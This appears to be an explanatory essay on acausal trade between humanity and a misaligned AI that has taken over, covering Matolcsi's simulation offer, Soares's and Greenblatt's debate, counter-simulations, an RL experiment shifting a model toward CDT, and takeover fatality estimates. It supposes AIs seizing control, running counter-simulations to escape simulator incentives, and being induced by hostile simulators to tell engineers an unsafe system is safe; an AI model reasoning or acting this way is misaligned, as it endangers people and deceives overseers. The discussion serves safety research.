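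Training could also reverse the trend. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 plays against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The training method samples 16 answers to the same prompt and scores each by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average −0.07 points and the defectors 1.07, so the training reinforces defection. The same happens in any mixed group, even though the copies would all do better if they all cooperated.

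After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and two switched the other way. It never said that cooperating with a twin was irrational before training, but it said so in 18 of 20 attempts afterwards. Developers are unlikely to train their models on this exact game, and more varied training with several agents might have a much weaker effect. But the experiment shows that a model can lose its preference for one-boxing when training rewards each copy for beating the others.

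A model's statements about decision theory are a poor guide in any case. Asked which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Yet in one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes, contrary to FDT, until it was instructed to ignore what philosophers think. In another informal test, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, all the major models took one box and sided with the "thirders" in a puzzle about a sleeper who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. Thirders count each waking separately, and an AI that counted copies of itself in the same way would take a large number of simulations as strong evidence that it was in one.

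### How far back would it go?

An updateless AI still has to decide which earlier state of knowledge to judge its policies from. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, finds the choice between EDT and UDT difficult for this reason. He has no doubt that an agent should commit to something like UDT from now on, if it can. He is much less sure whether it should judge its policies from an earlier point, perhaps its first coherent beliefs, a time when it was mostly ignorant of its own values, or even a state of ignorance about basic arithmetic.

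The answer could determine whether the AI accepts. If it goes back only to a point where it already knew that it was real and that humans had failed, it gives no weight to the worlds where humans succeeded, so their offer has no value to it. If it goes back to before it knew either fact, the offer does have value. If it goes back to before it knew what it wanted, it might help humans without being offered anything in return, because for all it knew it could have shared their goals. One commenter on Soares's 2022 post had some hope for this last possibility but admitted that the idea might be crazy. Another replied that an AI doesn't seem to need such a compassionate decision theory to take over the world.

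Going back that far also has a drawback. An agent that ignores its knowledge of arithmetic would have to pay Omega even if the "coin toss" depended on whether some digit of pi is odd and it had already calculated that digit. A paperclip maximiser would need a reason to adopt a starting point that it currently expects to leave it with fewer paperclips. If it began as a CDT agent and rewrote itself, it would have no causal reason to go back to a point before the rewrite.

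### Counter-simulations

An AI that took over could also run simulations of its own. Matolcsi considers an AI that cares only about its survival. It might conquer the universe, run many simulations of its early life, and let every copy survive. A young AI unsure whether it was simulated would then have to consider that its simulator might be its own older self, which would not punish it for taking over.

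Suppose humans succeed with weight 0.1 and run 1,000 simulations, in which an AI that harms humans has a 25% chance of survival. Humans fail with weight 0.9, in which case the real AI survives. Counting every copy equally, an AI that harms humans has about a 26% chance of surviving. But if it also runs a million simulations of itself whenever it wins, its chance rises to about 99.99%. It could still do slightly better by handing power to a successor aligned with humanity, because Matolcsi promises it certain survival in return. However, if it put the chance of the simulators breaking this promise above about 1 in 12,000, it would do better to keep the universe.

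Matolcsi doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this strategy. He argues that it should spare humans either way, because it would give up very little by doing so and would improve its chances if humans are simulating it. But the counter-simulations make it unlikely that humans are simulating it, so in this example sparing humans raises its overall chance of survival by only about 0.003 percentage points. The humans could run more simulations, but so could the AI, which has nine times the weight and a whole universe of resources.

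Counter-simulations don't work for a paperclip maximiser. It can offer its copies only planets that it already owns, so the total number of paperclips stays the same, whereas humanity's descendants can offer planets that the AI would not otherwise get. Counter-simulations therefore work best for AIs that care about the fate of the typical copy, which simulators could otherwise influence with the fewest resources.

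### Hostile simulators

If friendly simulators can influence an AI, hostile ones might too. In 2016, Christiano described a version of this danger involving the universal prior, an idealised way of assigning probabilities that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what one will observe, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere was using this prior, and reproduce that person's observations in their own universe. They would predict accurately until a decision came up that they wanted to influence.

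Yudkowsky raised a related worry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, that a distant superintelligence could simulate an AI so many times that the AI's most probable environment would be one the superintelligence controlled. In November 2024, Matolcsi argued that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior, because any AI that thinks it is probably simulated has to consider why, and one possible reason is that someone wants to influence the real AI.

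Suppose engineers ask an AI whether a new system is safe to switch on. A hostile simulator runs a million copies of this conversation and rewards every copy that says yes. If the AI cares about its own reward and counts copies equally, it will say yes in the real conversation too. An AI that counts total resources is harder to influence, because the hostile simulator has to commit more resources than anyone who wants an honest answer. Even so, the danger arises while humans are still in control, and Matolcsi's offer helps only after they have lost it.

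It would take the least to influence AIs that want little. In a February 2026 post called *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses reward-seekers, which want a high score on their current task and may not care what happens years later. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen warns that such AIs might respond to "remote incentives" from outsiders who have never gained access to the developer's systems.

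Matolcsi also suggests that friendly simulators could manipulate the AI's beliefs. They could put some simulated Earths in a small universe, so that an AI would suspect that the world outside was far larger and that even a small share of it was worth having. They could also tamper with an AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chance of solving alignment. A real AI that calculated a very low chance would then have to wonder whether someone had interfered with its calculation. But it would have the same reason to distrust its conclusion that sparing humans was worthwhile, and hostile simulators could tamper with an AI's reasoning too.

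Mallen suggests that developers try to produce AIs that respond only to incentives from the developers. That would protect an AI against hostile simulators while it was still under human control. If it took over anyway, it would probably ignore friendly simulators too.

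## Who would pay, and what humans should do

### How many branches survive?

Matolcsi expects humans in branches where alignment succeeded to pay AIs in other branches to spare the humans there, but Soares doubts that there are enough of these payers. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of survival without believing that humans survive in 20% of branches. Soares suspects that the outcome is already close to certain one way or the other, and that the 20% mostly reflects our ignorance about which way. He compares this to giving one-in-a-billion odds that something can travel faster than light, which doesn't mean that one photon in a billion does.

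Survivors could be too rare to obtain even one star by trading with an AI. Suppose that humans who failed would have needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, to succeed. The survivors then have a weight of about 2⁻⁷⁵, or one in 4 × 10²². To an AI that values every star equally, their entire universe is worth about as much as one star in the AI's own branch. If 10²⁴ star systems are within reach, the threshold is nearer 80 events. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares explained that he meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as this threshold, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

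The number of surviving branches depends on how long ago they split from ours. People in a branch that split off last year would remember us and badly want to save us, but if we were already failing last year, nearly all such branches are failing too. A branch that split off in the 1880s has had time to become far more competent, but its people have a great many failed versions of humanity to worry about and less reason to single out ours.

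Matolcsi argued that an AI only has to believe that civilisations roughly like ours sometimes succeed and make this sort of offer, so there is no need to start from the present. He and Greenblatt also argued that so small a share would make Soares's safety work pointless. Quantum events helped determine that Soares was born rather than a sibling. If all such events over the past 50 years could change humanity's chances by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, his life's work couldn't change them by more than that, and he would do better to buy malaria bednets.

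Greenblatt estimated the survivors' share by supposing that Soares thinks takeover would be one in 10 billion more likely if he had never existed. A single quantum event 35 years ago might have produced someone else as useful, so the share should be about one in 10 billion or more. Ten such events in the past decade might have spared Soares an illness and given him an extra week of work, which would still cut the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Both figures are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt admitted that one in 10 billion would still make trade difficult, because at that share, compensating the AI for a year's delay would take two whole universes on Ord's estimate.

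Soares replied that even in a fully deterministic universe, people have reason to act if they don't know how things will turn out. His work matters in worlds where it could change the outcome, and he might not be in one. This is a good answer, because a small chance that the world is finely balanced can make safety work worthwhile even though most of the worlds where humans fail were never close. So Greenblatt's argument suggests that survivors aren't vanishingly rare on average, but they could still be vanishingly rare in the worlds where they are needed. Greenblatt acknowledged that he was taking an average, which might be what counts for an updateless AI that judges its policies by what it knew before learning how hard alignment was.

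By the end, the two sides were closer than you might expect from the number. Soares thought it very likely that 75 events would have been enough 50 years ago. He guessed that it would take more starting from now, in a world that is otherwise doomed, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

### The insurance pool

Greenblatt thinks the payers need not be human. In a hypothetical insurance pool, civilisations that survive AI pay to save those that otherwise would not. If three species on different planets each face an independent 50% chance that their own AI kills them all, and any survivors pay to save the rest, everyone lives unless all three fail. Each species' risk falls from one-half to one-eighth. The species can't sign a contract, so each must expect the others to follow the policy they would all have wanted before they knew who would fail.

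Soares objected that competent civilisations would work out that they were competent and leave the insurance pool, just as nobody would share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. Greenblatt replied that people might have wanted to join at the age of 10, before any of them smoked. Soares accepted that it can make sense to ignore a fact when deciding, but only if someone offers more in return than the fact is worth. He thought a civilisation's knowledge of its own competence was worth a lot, so the policy would fail once civilisations had that knowledge.

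Greenblatt answered that nobody has to be fooled. If civilisations that look about as competent as ours each have an 85% risk of takeover, he would expect more than 0.1% to survive even in the worst tenth of cases. At exactly 0.1%, each survivor would have to rescue 999 others. If each rescue means making up for the resources lost to a year's delay, as estimated by Ord, all 999 would take about one part in 5 million of the survivor's resources.

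But if alignment is too hard for civilisations like ours, they may all fail together, and then the pool can't help any of them, however many join. Soares thinks there is a decent chance of this. Bringing in more varied species would help, but they might have odd ideas about what counts as saving us. He worries that they might give each human freedom and a budget of wishes, and that many humans would die as a result.

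Greenblatt's conservative guess was that evolved species control 1% of all resources and would devote a millionth of that to saving others from AI. He thought this total, one hundred-millionth of all resources, should be enough to keep humans from being killed. It is 50 times the share of resources lost to a year's delay on Ord's estimate, but only equal to Matolcsi's upper bound. Soares was willing to assume the 1%, but he doubted that species would devote a millionth of it to strangers when they could use it to help their own relatives in other branches.

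Other parties may also be making offers. For example, an AI elsewhere might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its last one into staples. Matolcsi thinks such parties would rarely offer more than humans for the Earth in particular, because they have no special attachment to it. Survivors might also prefer to use their resources to run simulations in which they rescue people like us, and offer AIs nothing. That might take fewer resources, but it would give the AI that took over our world no reason to spare anyone.

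### What Soares conceded

Soares had also argued that distant survivors couldn't direct their offers to the right AI. They don't know which civilisations failed, and most of those that seem plausible have almost no weight in reality. He compared this to gas once squeezed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles now, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Each bit of uncertainty that the survivors can't remove halves what they can offer a particular AI. If one branch in a billion survives and 50 bits remain, offering a universe again buys about one star. Soares thought 1,000 bits might well remain.

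Matolcsi replied that the AI is in the same position. Suppose there are two AIs with different goals, one real and one simulated, and neither can tell which it is. If each knows that the simulated one will receive 10 planets for giving up one, both should give up a planet, even though the simulators never guessed what the real AI was like.

When he and Soares could not agree, Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet and asked for judges. While they worked out the terms in private, he persuaded Soares on two points. First, the simulators' uncertainty need not matter, because they could wait until aliens in their own territory were about to launch a misaligned AI and use that as their sample. Second, even if their uncertainty is large, an AI should accept the offer as long as the simulations are convincing and it can't predict any difference between the values of real and simulated AIs. Soares called his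 own earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect".

He still thought the whole arrangement reduces to selling humans to nearby aliens. The aliens could hide, wait for an AI to spare its makers at a cost of one star, and then pay it two. They would get the same result by introducing themselves, buying the makers from the AI for one star and giving the makers another. That would be ordinary trade, since the buyer and seller meet. An AI that expects such buyers has a reason to keep its makers, or at least scans of their brains.

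Soares expects the results to be strange more often than nice, because nobody knows why aliens would want us. When people say they would rescue aliens from a rogue AI, they don't usually add "if those aliens would have done the same for us". They seem to be motivated by kindness, not a binding agreement, and other species may have very different motives. Soares conceded that the share of aliens who would act out of obligation is not vanishingly small. Matolcsi would also run simulations, to influence AIs that eventually discover no friendly aliens are within reach.

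### What a successful bargain would not prevent

If the bargain works, the AI has a reason not to destroy humanity once it is in control, but the payment is too small to affect how it takes control. In a 2023 comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the risk that a takeover kills billions of people at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, so even a slight preference for sparing them or a small payment could be enough to keep them alive. He was more worried about war between AIs, because one AI might end up with a much larger share of resources by expanding a couple of days sooner, even though AIs as a group would gain almost nothing.

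Greenblatt reached similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die, and there is about a 25% chance that everyone does. He puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. The takeover itself adds roughly 5%, and AIs that actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, add about 4%. A tiny incentive could prevent many of the deaths from industrial expansion but would prevent few of the others.

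His estimates already assume about an 85% chance that an AI will have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, either because it cares a little or because someone pays it. One reader gave only a 1% chance to payment from branches where humans survive, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens.

Another reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans might spend nothing on them, just as someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, not 1% apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would actually give up a billionth of its resources. The objection has less force against Matolcsi's offer, which doesn't rely on the AI caring about humans.

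Surviving humans might not have much of a world left. Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Matolcsi would give only the lower amount, 2 planets, for such digital copies, and only if they had experiences like ours.

Even on the best terms, the AI keeps nearly all of the universe. One of Matolcsi's critics thought this loss mattered far more than the deaths of billions, which would set the population back by only a few decades of growth. Matolcsi has a lot of sympathy for this view and says people should still try to prevent takeover in the usual ways. The critic added that trade can only multiply what humans win for themselves. The more branches they succeed in, the more they can offer in the others, so the bargain gives them no reason to work on anything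 else.

### Should people promise to pay?

Matolcsi wanted to promise now because he didn't trust his future self. Today he is afraid that AI will kill everyone he knows, and giving up a few planets to prevent that seems trivial to him. If AI goes well, then a million years later he might be a total utilitarian, who cares only about the total amount of good in all worlds, and he would see trading 10 planets for one as a waste.

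Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, advised him to promise only to think carefully about the plan later and to carry it out if it still seemed good, because acausal trade could be dangerous and a strong commitment might be hard to escape if it turned out to be a mistake. Wei Dai said that nothing people do today can bind their successors, just as an adult will ignore his childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever got rich.

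Matolcsi thought a rich adult would probably keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Dai answered that money is worth less to us as we get more of it, partly because we run out of useful things to buy. Future utilitarians who can turn every extra planet into something they value won't have this problem, so a hundred-millionth would be a much bigger sacrifice for them.

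Another commenter suggested that the AI would put the chance that the simulators honor their offer at 50% and accept anyway. But the simulators would then have to offer twice as much. When humans succeed with weight 0.1, they would need to offer more than 18 planets for one instead of more than nine, so Matolcsi's 10 would no longer be enough. A larger offer would solve this unless the AI thinks the simulators are very unlikely to honor it.

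Somebody asked Dai why, if promises don't bind, he expected his future self to follow UDT. Dai replied that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, and that if his future self followed something like it, he would do so because he thought it right, not because of an earlier commitment. Another commenter cared only about the real world and saw no reason to pay for the sake of worlds that turned out not to exist. People with this view might want to bind themselves in advance, but if they didn't, they would have no reason to pay afterwards.

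Greenblatt thinks a promise matters only under fairly narrow assumptions. Someone who cares equally about all worlds can just pay later. A UDT agent will pay without having promised, and a CDT agent gains nothing by influencing distant aliens through its own example. That leaves EDT agents who care more about their own world than about others. A public statement could still help an AI predict what humans will do.

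In the end Matolcsi made a weaker promise. If humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. He will argue for the plan, and devote a significant part of his own resources to it if necessary, unless a new objection turns up or the plan would take more than a small fraction of the universe. He asked others to say the same.

### Should humans act as if they are simulated?

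If the AI should suspect that it is in a simulation, so should the people around it. Matolcsi accepts this but concludes that it should hardly affect what we do. In the simulations he proposes, the AI is being tested, and it's unclear whether the simulators want anything from the humans. His best guess is that they want us to behave morally, which we should do anyway. He might also be especially kind to young AIs, since their descendants could be the simulators. He finds it a little suspicious that the existence of godlike simulators would make so little difference, and he sometimes tries praying in case they answer.

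Some people argue that we should act as if we are in base reality because we can affect much more there. Matolcsi doubts this because the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that even a small fraction of it would be worth more than everything we can see. Greenblatt thinks the question makes almost no difference to someone who has a sensible decision theory, values each additional unit of resources about equally and already works on the long-term future.

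A commenter suggested that we should stop mistreating crows, in case their descendants control another branch and would reward us. Matolcsi agreed that we should treat animals well but thought this was a weak reason. Some of the humans who come to control the universe may remember being afraid that AI would kill their families, whereas crows 50 million years ago did not hope that their descendants would reward primates for being kind.

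In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson (2026) argues that our period is just what a trader would want to simulate. He says civilisation is about to become able to make lasting deals, and a simulation would show who ends up in power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even if someone made the simulation for entertainment, they could sell the results to traders. One reader replied that people produce plenty of information they never sell. Another replied that entertainers might rerun events until something exciting happened, which would make the results less useful.

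Dai thought Davidson sounded too sure. Every known decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can be confident that acausal trade happens at all. There may also be too many civilisations to simulate them all, and traders would then have to examine a sample and treat the rest according to what they found. A civilisation could benefit from the good behaviour of others without rewarding anyone itself, and if enough did this, trade might collapse. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times. Civilisations could then reward only those they see rewarding others, although he wasn't sure that they could reach this arrangement.

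Other writers think about general norms more than particular deals. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that civilisations reasoning about one another would tend to reach shared norms, such as respect for boundaries, and that being good in fairly ordinary ways is a sensible response. Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, suggests that humans may have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that follows whatever norms prevail in the cosmos, and that concern for humans alone might be unwise.

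In 2018, Christiano made a more specific proposal about reciprocity while asking when humans should be willing to hand the world to an AI that doesn't share their values. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* summarises his argument, which relies on the golden rule. We could simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its people the real world and give them control of it, with a probability equal to the chance that they would do the same for others. If civilisations elsewhere reason in the same way, people like us might receive a world from them. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value that humans lose by failing at alignment, but said that further thought could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90%.

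This requires humans to recognise a civilisation that would return the favour. A civilisation that would give its world to anyone is no better than a random successor, so we would also have to check that it would give its world only to those who would return the favour. A commenter pointed out that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than its simulators, so we can't just put it in our position and watch what it does. Christiano replied that we could fake the results of its experiments. Simulating a person who believes they have seen an enormous computation takes little more computing power than simulating the person.
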